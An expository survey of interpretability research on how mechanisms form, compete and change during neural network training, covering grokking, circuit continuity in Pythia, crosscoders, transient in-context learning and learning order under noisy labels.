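Mechanism and behavior changed at different times in BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words. Some attention heads in a trained BERT specialize in grammatical relations, which Chen and colleagues call syntactic attention structure. One head might link verbs to their objects, and another might link nouns to their adjectives. They measured this structure by checking how often the word a head attended to most was the grammatically related one. They measured grammatical ability by counting how often the model scored the correct sentence in a pair higher than the incorrect one, using 67 sets of 1,000 pairs.

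In three runs with different seeds, the loss fell steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of this drop and then leveled off. Grammatical accuracy began to rise sharply afterwards, while the loss was still falling. Both changes were still clear when Chen and colleagues replaced accuracy with continuous scores. For a short time, the models had the internal structure without much of the ability that seems to depend on it.

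To test whether the ability really depends on the structure, the researchers trained further models with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{original}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(i, j),$$

where $\gamma(i,j)$ is the strongest attention between two grammatically related words. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. The results after 100,000 steps were as follows.

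| Syntactic attention | Loss | Grammatical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the structure lowered grammatical accuracy. General damage from the extra term probably didn't cause this, because promoting the structure raised the loss even more and left grammar unharmed. However, the suppressed models kept about 70% of the accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues describe syntactic attention as necessary for handling complex grammar, although they acknowledge that the models eventually find other ways to represent some of it. The results in the table fit "helpful" better than "necessary". Across 25 other BERT runs, the amount of syntactic attention also didn't predict grammatical accuracy, but this could mean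 that a model needs a certain amount and gains nothing from more.

The experiment also showed that syntactic attention competes with something else the models learn. When the researchers suppressed syntactic attention, the loss dropped sharply at around step 6,000, earlier than in normal training, which suggests that the models were learning an alternative strategy. If the researchers lifted the suppression before this drop, syntactic attention recovered and formed sooner than usual. If they lifted it much later, syntactic attention never rose sharply. Lifting it during the drop produced the worst models.

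Either of two behaviors can delay or prevent the other, so the gap between them isn't fixed. A change in the training setup that weakens one may shift when both emerge.

### Grokking and the order of memorization

In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), using a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 113, the kind of task Vaintrob used to illustrate his doubts about checkpoints. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but failed on the rest until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training examples).

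They also worked out the general algorithm that the trained network uses. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and checks every possible answer $c$ against the result. The score for $c$ is roughly

$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a + b - c)\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\},$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are weights. Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. One frequency wouldn't be enough. With $k = 14$ alone, an answer that is off by 8 would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With all five frequencies and equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 only about 1.4.

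Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it at earlier points in training. Their restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the network's output, so it measures how well the general algorithm would do on its own. Their excluded loss removes those frequencies and tests what remains on the training examples, which indicates how much the network still relies on memorization. They used these two measures to divide training into three phases.

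| Epochs | Phase | Loss on new sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorization | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network built the general algorithm during the second phase, but its loss on new sums dropped only in the third, when weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights toward zero, removed the memorized solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same three phases in networks that learned other mathematical operations, although the phases partly overlapped.

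If a researcher wants to study memorization, the general algorithm is the confounder, and only checkpoints from around epoch 1,400 or earlier isolate memorization well. The general algorithm grows throughout the roughly 8,000 epochs between the end of memorization and the start of cleanup, and the network increasingly uses it even for sums it has memorized. A researcher who looked only at accuracy on new sums would mistake this whole period for a gap between the two behaviors.

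Vaintrob is right to doubt early checkpoints if the goal is to study the general algorithm. The best place to study it is the final network, after cleanup has removed the memorized solution.

Language models may not follow this pattern. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or a similar constraint, and with enough training data, the losses on sums seen in training and on unseen sums fell together. Most of a language model's training text is closer to the case with plenty of data, since the model reads it only about once. Passages repeated many times could behave more like the small set of sums.

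### Hidden progress before a score moves

Grokking is an example of hidden progress, in which a mechanism develops while the usual scores stay flat. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found another example in sparse parity, a task in which a few unknown bits out of many determine the label. They proved that an idealized network trained on this task does little better than guessing, with an error rate of at least 49%, for almost the entire period before it succeeds.

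Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that the jump comes from random search, in which the weights change at random until they happen to reach the solution. If it did, a checkpoint from before the jump would have learned nothing about the parity, and a gap would be as clean as it looked. But in a million trials, no network succeeded very early, although a random search would be most likely to succeed at the start. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights and much less on which examples the network saw.

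The network makes progress because the gradient favors the relevant bits slightly from the start. Consider a unit that outputs $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function with slope $\sigma'$. Early in training, the push on weight $i$ is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[y\,x_i\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)]$. If the label is $y = x_1x_2x_3$, the pushes on a relevant and an irrelevant weight are proportional to

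$$\mathbb{E}[x_2x_3\,\sigma'(w \cdot x)] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[x_1x_2x_3x_4\,\sigma'(w \cdot x)].$$

When the label is the parity of three bits, no single bit correlates with it. But the slope of a unit's activation function depends on all the bits at once, so the gradients for weights on both relevant and irrelevant bits can be nonzero. The gradient for a relevant bit involves a product of two bits, while the gradient for an irrelevant bit involves a product of four, and for suitable units the first gradient is larger. Training amplifies this small difference step by step until the network can combine the relevant bits.

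A confounder that scores zero may therefore be partly learned. This does no harm if the researcher only compares output scores, because a partly learned parity doesn't affect the outputs yet. But it can mislead a researcher who is looking for mechanisms, because some of the components found in the early checkpoint may belong to the confounder. In the grokking case even the scores are affected, because the network answers the training sums correctly throughout while the general algorithm gradually replaces memorization.

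The best check is to look for the confounder's mechanism directly, as Nanda and colleagues did. This requires knowing what the finished mechanism looks like, and it can miss an earlier version that works differently, such as one using other frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also say that their analysis took a lot of manual work, applies only to small networks on one task and can't predict when a transition will happen. For most behaviors of language models, a short anneal of the checkpoint is a more realistic check, though it can't distinguish a partly formed confounder from one that the model learns quickly from scratch.

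### Sharp changes beneath a smooth loss

Apart from the bump for induction heads, a language model's loss curve usually looks smooth. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that sudden changes happen throughout training, but averaging the loss hides them. If a hundred skills each appear suddenly at different steps, the average loss declines gradually.

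Looking at the loss on individual tokens is a first step, but one token can require several skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore also split the change in each token's loss by direction in the space of weights. If $b$ is one of a set of perpendicular directions of length 1, then between two checkpoints

$$L(x; w_{t+1}) - L(x; w_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x; w_t)\rangle\,\langle b, w_{t+1} - w_t\rangle.$$

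Each term is the slope of the loss along one direction times how far the weights moved in that direction. The full method, POLCA, uses the directions in which the loss curves most and adds a correction for curvature. It then groups tokens whose losses change similarly along the same direction.

One test of POLCA used a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not isolate carrying a 1. In the best of these groups, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. About 36% of the POLCA groups also had a sudden change after the overall loss had leveled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

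The comparison favors POLCA somewhat because it forms separate groups for every direction, which gives it more chances to produce one very pure group. The researchers also dropped about half of the tokens for each direction because the loss on those tokens increased along it. A second experiment, on a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, produced groups with recognizable grammatical themes, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. These results are harder to judge because the researchers chose the final labels partly by hand.

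If Kangaslahti and colleagues are right, many behaviors may form quickly enough to leave a gap even when this isn't visible in the loss. But a sudden change along one direction isn't enough to create a gap between checkpoints, because the weights move in all directions at once and no checkpoint contains the movement along just one of them. Finding these changes also takes far more checkpoints than any public suite offers. In the addition experiment, the researchers recorded the loss every 20 steps, while Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training.

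### Clamping parts of a network during training

Checkpoints show when a mechanism appears, but not what delayed it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for finding the cause, called clamping. It fixes part of a network's internal activity throughout training to the values that a perfect version of that part would produce, while the rest of the network learns.

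In the simplest form of their toy model, gradient descent adjusts three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ to make their product equal to 1, using the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$. As with the two layers of a linear network, each number grows slowly while the others are small. Clamping one or two of them at 1 removes most of the delay. The table shows when the product reaches 10% and 90% of its final value if the unclamped numbers start at 0.01 and gradient descent takes small steps.

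| Numbers still learning | Product reaches 10% | Product reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Two | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Three | 98.0 | 100.0 |

The rise takes about two units of time in every row. With three numbers, it looks like a sudden transition only because it follows a long plateau. The toy model also has hidden progress. At time 95, each of the three numbers has reached 0.2, but their product is only 0.008.

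Singh and colleagues applied clamping to a two-layer transformer that forms induction heads. The network saw images of two handwritten characters, each with a random label, and then had to label another image of one of those characters. The transition was still sudden when the researchers clamped attention to the previous token from the start of training. When they clamped everything involved in finding the matching image, so that the network only had to learn to copy the label, the loss fell smoothly from the beginning. They concluded that the transition comes from three parts that depend on one another: passing information to the next position, finding the match and copying the label.

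A similar test on checkpoints from a normal run was misleading. The researchers replaced the matching step in these checkpoints with a perfect one and measured the loss, and copying also seemed to appear in a sudden transition. Copying is easy to learn by itself, but in a normal run it gives the network little benefit until the network can find the match, so the two improve together. A sweep would have correctly shown that matching and copying appear together, but not why they do.

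Clamping also showed what delays the transition. Adding more kinds of characters made the network slower to learn matching but not copying, while adding more possible labels made it slower to learn copying but not matching. A researcher who can choose the training data could use such results to widen the gap between two behaviors by making the confounder harder to learn without affecting the target.

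In principle, a researcher could also clamp a confounder inactive throughout training, so that not even a partial version develops. This would be a stronger test than using a checkpoint from before the confounder appears, but it produces a different network. When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention, their models developed another strategy earlier than usual, and a clamped network might likewise learn the target behavior differently.

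Clamping requires a detailed understanding of the mechanism as well. Singh and colleagues couldn't copy finished weights from another run, because networks with different seeds store the same information in different places. They had to specify the activity instead. Clamping also requires new training runs. Theirs took about seven minutes each on a laptop, but for a language model a researcher would need the training data and enough computing power to repeat at least the early part of training.

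## Whether an early behavior survives in the trained model

A checkpoint sweep can isolate a mechanism early in training, but most researchers want to understand the finished model. Pythia at step 3,000 has 98% of its training left, and by the end one of four things will have happened to a mechanism found at that step.

| What happens to the mechanism | Behavior in the trained model | What the early experiment reveals about the trained model |
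|---|---|---|
| It stays in the same components | Present | How the behavior works and which components produce it |
| It moves to other components | Present | How the behavior works, but not where |
| A different mechanism replaces it | Present | Very little |
| It disappears along with the behavior | Absent | Nothing directly |

Continuity holds in the first two cases and fails in the others. The third is the most dangerous because the model's test scores can look the same as in the first. Researchers seldom know which case applies. Biderman and colleagues point out that most work on circuits examines one model, often at one checkpoint.

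### Circuits that keep their algorithm

The best evidence for continuity in language models comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024). They traced circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the task they studied most closely, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

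The trained models solve this in three steps. Some heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has occurred twice. A second group uses this to steer later heads away from that name. Finally, name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output, while copy suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated one.

Individual attention heads changed function during training, but the model's performance on the tasks did not suffer. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Another head specialized in successors, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", but lost this role near the end of training, just as a third head took it on.

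To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues calculated, for each of the three steps,

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of switching off the heads of the expected type}}{\text{effect of switching off all heads that could feed into this step}}.$$

The effect here is the change in the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. They stayed fairly steady through the rest of training and did not jump when individual heads changed roles.

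With a share of 50%, a second method could account for the other half. The measurements also began only once every type of head was in place, so the model could have used a different method at earlier checkpoints. These tasks are easy enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues think that harder tasks could show less stability because they allow more possible algorithms.

A researcher running a sweep therefore shouldn't switch off the same numbered head at every checkpoint. Switching off the first name mover throughout would have an effect at step 5,000 and probably little at the end, which would look as if the model had replaced its mechanism. It is safer to identify the name movers again at each checkpoint and switch off whichever heads have that role.

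### The time course of factual recall

Turnover among heads also occurs in a larger model. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) followed OLMo-7B as it learned 160 facts, such as that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. It used 40 checkpoints from the first 838 billion tokens of training, plus the final model at 2.7 trillion. By 104 billion tokens, the model's first choice was right for 80% of facts about places and sports. It took until 293 billion to reach 80% on facts whose answer is a person's name, such as the author of a book. Many more prominent people than places appear in the training data, which probably makes the right name harder to pick out.

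Researchers traced which components contributed to each predicted word and sorted them by how widely they were used. General heads contributed throughout the sentences, while answer-specific heads contributed only to the answers of particular facts. During training, the number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. The set of general heads stayed fairly close to the final one, but the set of answer-specific heads changed constantly. After 838 billion training tokens, the overlap between the answer-specific heads and their final set, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was only 0.2. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, were more stable than attention heads.

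The figure of 0.2 probably overstates the turnover. Nearly 1.9 trillion tokens of training separate the two checkpoints. Each head can also belong to only one category, so a head that first helps recall Canada's capital and later helps recall every capital leaves the answer-specific group, although it still contributes to the same answer. Hakimi and colleagues didn't test whether the model's method of recall had changed, so their results are compatible with any of the first three cases in the table.

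### Matching features with crosscoders

Researchers can also follow features instead of heads. Features are the pieces of information that a network represents internally. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Many of these features are interpretable, such as one that is active on plural nouns. But if researchers train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, feature 500 in one dictionary does not correspond to feature 500 in another.

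A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. Let $x_c$ be the internal vector of checkpoint $c$ for some piece of text. The crosscoder computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^c\, x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W_{\text{dec}}^c\, f + b_{\text{dec}}^c,$$

where $f$ lists how active each feature is and $\hat{x}_c$ is the reconstruction of $x_c$. The checkpoints share $f$, but each has its own vector for every feature, stored as a column of $W_{\text{dec}}^c$. Training lowers the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, which grows with the lengths of their vectors. If a checkpoint doesn't use a feature, its vector for that feature therefore shrinks toward zero.

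Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on the middle layer of three models with about a billion parameters each. They then estimated how much each feature helped with subject-verb agreement. A feature's indirect effect, $\text{IE}_c$, is how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall at checkpoint $c$ without the feature. Its relative effect is

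$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_{c'}|}.$$

The table gives the relative effects of four features in Pythia at three points in training.

| Feature is active on | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
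| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Pythia's accuracy on agreement passed 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed about the same, but the features behind it kept changing. Most features that were important at 4 billion tokens still mattered at the end of training, while others mattered only at that earlier point, and new ones appeared later. The features generally shifted from representing particular word pieces to representing grammatical categories. In the multilingual model BLOOM, some early features worked for a single language, and later ones more often worked for several.

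A mechanism can be partly kept and partly replaced, so the four cases are better seen as points on a scale. A researcher who studied agreement at 4 billion tokens would probably learn something about the final Pythia model, but would miss the features that appeared later.

The relative effect misses some changes. It uses absolute values, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another scores 0.5 at both, the same as a feature that helps equally at both. It also doesn't show how large the effects are. Since the crosscoders cover only one layer, two checkpoints could share a feature that later layers use differently. Bayazit and colleagues add that they estimated the effects from gradients, which doesn't guarantee a causal relationship, and that interpreting the features is partly subjective.

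Other work suggests that features change fastest at the beginning of training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) also used crosscoders and found that most features begin to form around a specific point in training, with more complex ones forming later. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) found that features in two small Pythia models appeared, disappeared and reorganized about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. About 50 features formed a stable core that was largely fixed by the end of that first 1%. In Pythia, this is around step 1,400, so continuity with the trained model is most doubtful for checkpoints before that.

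Another method is to match features between separately trained autoencoders, as the forum post *sparse features through time* did for checkpoints of the smallest widely used Pythia model. However, work cited by Biderman and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features if their starting weights differ. A feature without a match may therefore still exist in the model.

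### In-context learning that fades

Small transformers can lose a behavior altogether while their training loss keeps improving. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input without changing the weights. Their transformers saw eight labeled images of handwritten characters and then had to label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, and the eight examples always included some of the same character as the ninth. A network could therefore copy the label from the examples or memorize it.

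To test for copying, the researchers relabeled the characters 0 and 1 at random, which made memorized labels useless. The networks became good at this test and then lost the ability, although they still labeled the training images perfectly. An earlier study with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked, so its results showed no decline.

Wider networks and data with more kinds of characters slowed the decline. Penalizing large weights seemed to prevent it. Natural text contains many different words, most of them rare, and developers of language models usually penalize large weights. This may be why nobody had documented such a loss in large language models by 2023. These results show that a behavior can disappear, but not that it often does in large language models.

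### The same heads in a different algorithm

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, identifies what replaces in-context learning. The experiments used a two-layer transformer and only two labeled examples per input. The final network had memorized which label belongs to which character, but it could use this knowledge only if the right label appeared somewhere in the input.

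Both strategies give the right answer on the training data, so accuracy on ordinary inputs would not have revealed a change from one to the other. The researchers instead swapped the labels of the two examples. A network that copies from the input then gives the swapped label, and one that relies on memory gives the original. The networks moved gradually from copying to memory between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

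The researchers then swapped layers between checkpoints. When they gave earlier checkpoints the final network's second layer, the behavior hardly changed, even at checkpoints where the network was still copying from the input. When they held the first layer fixed at some point in training, the behavior stayed as it was at that point, whatever happened to the second layer. The induction heads, which are in the second layer, kept copying labels to the output, but the first layer stopped passing them information from the previous position, so they became part of the memory strategy.

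Tigges and colleagues found the reverse, that the heads changed while the algorithm stayed the same. A researcher who switched off the second-layer heads early and late in training would probably see a large effect both times and wrongly conclude that the mechanism had not changed.

A simplified model explains why one strategy appears first and then gives way. It has four vectors. The shared second layer corresponds to $b$ and $c$, the first layer's role in copying to $a$, and its role in the memory strategy to $d$. Starred letters are the values the network should learn, and the loss is

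$$L = (E_1 + \mu)\,E_2 + \alpha\,\lVert a \otimes d\rVert^2,$$

$$E_1 = \lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2, \qquad E_2 = \lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2.$$

The network learns copying first because $d$ has eight times as many entries as $a$ and takes longer to learn. Once it has learned copying, $E_1$ is zero, but the loss is still about $\mu E_2$, so gradient descent keeps improving $d$. The last term penalizes having both $a$ and $d$, and $a$ eventually returns to zero. If $\mu$ is zero, copying is as good as memory in the long run, and the network keeps copying because it learned that first.

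This suggested that copying might last if it were no worse than memory. Copying normally requires the model to match two different drawings of the same character, so the researchers made the relevant example identical to the image being labeled. Copying then persisted, and it showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model either.

The two strategies also help each other. When the researchers trained the network on data that only copying could solve, learning stalled for a long time. The network learned quickly once they gave it the finished second layer from a run that had ended with the memory strategy. An early checkpoint can separate copying from memory as a behavior, but its second layer already contains parts that both mechanisms use, so switching those parts off would not isolate a mechanism specific to copying.

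### From induction heads to function vectors

Language models may also replace one mechanism of in-context learning with another. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task the examples demonstrate, such as turning words into their opposites. To find function vector heads, they gave a model examples with shuffled answers, replaced a head's output with its average output on examples with correct answers, and measured how much this raised the score of the right answer.

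In all seven Pythia models studied, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. These step counts are rough because they come from only eight checkpoints. Many heads that ended up as function vector heads had looked like induction heads earlier in training, and their induction scores fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed from a function vector head to an induction head.

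In the finished models, switching off function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples. Some induction heads are also function vector heads, so switching off induction heads seemed to matter too. When the researchers spared the strongest function vector heads, switching off induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as switching off random heads.

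Accuracy on these tasks starts to improve when induction heads form, long before function vector heads appear. This suggests that the models first rely on induction heads and later depend on them less. Nobody has directly measured the early reliance, because Yin and Steinhardt switched off heads only in finished models. Repeating their experiment on checkpoints from, say, steps 4,000 and 16,000 would show whether the explanation is right.

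Falling induction scores are also ambiguous. Induction in these heads may have been replaced by a more effective mechanism, as Yin and Steinhardt favor, or the heads may still perform induction alongside other functions that draw some of their attention elsewhere. Either way, it matters how a researcher defines the target behavior. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the difference in loss between early and late tokens in a text, induction heads still mattered more than function vector heads in most of the larger models. An early checkpoint could therefore be a good guide to how the final model copies phrases but a poor guide to how it learns tasks from examples.

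### Leftover neurons from early training

The leftover neurons in Saphra's argument, which respond mainly to one class of image, cast doubt on the premise that an early checkpoint has few behaviors of its own. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed these neurons through 90 epochs of training in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They measured each neuron's selectivity as

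$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activity for the class it responds to most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all other classes. A neuron that is three times as active for cats as for everything else scores 0.5.

Selectivity jumped during the first epoch. It fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but never disappeared, and it stayed high in the last layers. Removing the most selective neurons from the early and middle layers generally did more harm in the first epochs than later, though the effect was weak in one group of layers. Removing randomly chosen neurons did even more harm throughout, so the early network did not depend only on the selective neurons.

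The researchers also discouraged selectivity in these layers during training. Strong suppression from the start lowered the final accuracy, but the same suppression starting after the first epoch made almost no difference. Earlier work had found that preventing selectivity did little harm and sometimes helped, but it had used weaker suppression.

Ranadive and colleagues suspect that the neurons are part of a crude shortcut that the network uses while it still behaves almost like a linear one. If so, an early checkpoint classifies images using a shortcut that the trained network largely no longer uses, and that shortcut could confound an experiment on another behavior. The final network still contains the neurons, so finding them at both checkpoints is no evidence that they have the same function in both.

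### Early errors that persist

Some early confounders never go away. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a version of Meta's OPT language model on 100 million words and tested it on 67 kinds of sentence pairs, each pair with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. They compared the model's average preference in the first 30% of its checkpoints with that in the last 30%.

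| Preference early in training | Preference late in training | Kinds of sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | Grammatical | 34 |
| Ungrammatical | Grammatical | 9 |
| Ungrammatical | Ungrammatical | 24 |
| Grammatical | Ungrammatical | 0 |

Two-word statistics could explain some of the 24 persistent errors. For example, "What songs could Ann write and Tom sing?" is grammatical and "What could Ann write songs and Tom sing?" is not, but "What could" is a much more common beginning than "What songs". As with word frequency, no choice of checkpoint removes this influence. The nine errors that the model corrected are a different problem because they are present at an early checkpoint but absent from the trained model.

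The number of persistent errors is less reliable than it looks. Manna and colleagues acknowledge that many of the test sentences are odd, and that some pairs use different verbs, which affects the comparison. They also added up perplexities (a measure of how unexpected the model finds a sentence), so a few very strange sentences can determine the result for a whole category. The model was also weak, with lower average accuracy than a model that only counts five-word sequences, and longer training might have corrected more of the errors. Even when the same wrong preference appears early and late in training, that doesn't prove that the same mechanism causes it both times.

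### How to test for continuity

No single test establishes continuity, because each can give the wrong answer in a different way.

| Test | What success shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the same components at both checkpoints | The components matter at both | They may have joined a different algorithm; if the test fails, other components may have taken over the old one |
| Switch off components with the same role at both checkpoints | Components of this type still matter | Another method may use the same types of components |
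| Match features | Both checkpoints represent the same information | Later layers may use it differently |
| Transfer weights, activations or an intervention from one checkpoint to the other | The transferred part still works in its new surroundings | The rest of the mechanism may have changed |
| Use inputs on which the old and new mechanisms give different answers | Which mechanism determines the output | A mechanism that nobody thought of |

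The last test usually takes the least work, and it is the only one that doesn't need access to the model's internals. But it requires a guess about what might have replaced the early behavior. Singh and colleagues could swap the labels because they already suspected that the network might have memorized them.

A more demanding test is to take a vector that makes an early checkpoint copy when added to its activations, and add it to the final model's activations. If the final model copies too, the two models probably represent that instruction in the same way. If it doesn't, the final model may have dropped the mechanism, or it may store the same information in a different direction. Finding the vector again at each checkpoint and transferring it between neighboring checkpoints can help distinguish the two. If the vector rotates gradually, that suggests the mechanism survived. If the transfer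 suddenly fails between two checkpoints, the researcher should look there for a replacement mechanism.

A successful transfer can also be misleading. In the two-layer transformer, the final second layer worked perfectly when swapped into much earlier checkpoints, even though the algorithm had changed, because the change was in the first layer. A transfer test therefore has to cover every part of the mechanism, including the parts that supply its inputs.

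Switching off components in the final model can also mislead, because other components may compensate for the loss. Tigges and colleagues think this may explain why performance stayed stable while heads changed roles. A small effect in the final model is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism has gone. Identifying the components again at several intermediate checkpoints, and measuring the effect of switching them off at each one, at least shows whether the effect faded gradually or disappeared when something else emerged.

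## Tests in which the confounder is known

Researchers studying an ordinary language model can seldom check whether a checkpoint has separated two behaviors correctly, because they don't know the correct separation. In some experiments they do know it, usually because they planted the confounder themselves, for example by mislabeling some images. They can then count how many examples a checkpoint sorts correctly.

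### Mislabeled examples

Neural networks can memorize completely random labels, but when only some of the labels are wrong, they usually fit the correct ones first. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on data partly replaced with noise. Accuracy on clean, unseen images peaked early, before the networks had fit their training data, and then fell as they memorized the noise. A checkpoint from around the peak has most of the general ability and little of the memorization.

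The same paper trained 100 networks for a single pass through the data, each with different starting weights and a different order of examples. Nearly all the networks got certain images right and certain others wrong. On random data, this difference between easy and hard examples was much smaller. The order of learning is therefore partly reproducible even for individual examples, at least in small image classifiers.

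In the grokking experiments, by contrast, the network memorized first and learned the general rule much later. Modular addition has few patterns that gradient descent can find early, while images of the same class share shapes and colors that a network can learn quickly. Whether early checkpoints keep memorization and lose generalization, as Vaintrob worries, therefore depends on the task.

A short calculation shows why wrong labels come later in image classification. Suppose there are two classes, a share $\rho$ of the labels is wrong, and the network has so far learned only features that all images of a class have in common. It can't tell a mislabeled image from a correctly labeled one, so it gives the true class the same probability $p$ in both cases. The average loss is

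$$-(1-\rho)\ln p - \rho \ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 1-\rho$. At that point the correctly labeled images have a loss of $-\ln(1-\rho)$ and the mislabeled ones a loss of $-\ln\rho$.

| Share of wrong labels | Loss on correctly labeled images | Loss on mislabeled images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 40% | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The gradient on an image's score has size $\rho$ if its label is correct and $1-\rho$ if it is wrong. Once the shared features can't reduce the loss any further, each wrong label affects the weights more than each correct one, and the network starts to memorize the wrong labels. Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this for linear classifiers in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, so a network doesn't have to be deep to learn the shared features before it memorizes wrong labels.

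Their remedy uses the early predictions without stopping early. During training, the program keeps a running average $t_i$ of the network's past predictions for each image $i$, and adds a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{original}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 - \langle p_i, t_i\rangle\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the current prediction. The term gets smaller as $p_i$ agrees more with $t_i$, so it holds the network to what it predicted before memorization set in. Unlike a single early checkpoint, the network can go on learning from the correct labels.

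### Rare examples that look like errors

Other methods use training time or early loss to find the wrong labels. In co-teaching, which Han, Yao and colleagues proposed in 2018, two networks train side by side, and each picks the examples with the lowest loss for the other to learn from. The researcher must know or estimate the share of wrong labels to decide how many examples to keep. The table above suggests that this approach works best when errors are few, since the losses on correctly and wrongly labeled examples move closer together as errors become more common. It also relies on the errors being scattered. If annotators consistently label huskies in snow as wolves, the mistake is a simple pattern that the network may learn early.

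The worst problem is that correct but rare examples also have a high loss early in training. In an invented example, a dataset has 10,000 images, of which 1,000 are mislabeled, 500 are correct but rare and 8,500 are ordinary. Suppose an early checkpoint has a high loss on 90% of the mislabeled images (900), 60% of the rare ones (300) and 3% of the ordinary ones (255). Only 62% of the images flagged this way are mislabeled, and a researcher who deletes every flagged image also loses most of the rare ones.

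If a network learns both mislabeled and rare examples late, no choice of checkpoint will separate them. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, found that learning time alone distinguished them poorly, but forgetting time did better. They trained a network on one half of the data, then continued on the other half and recorded when it began to get examples from the first half wrong. It forgot mislabeled examples quickly and rare ones more slowly, presumably because other images support the rare ones but contradict the wrong labels. Similarly, when two behaviors appear at the same time in a checkpoint sweep, further training on data that supports only one of them may separate them.

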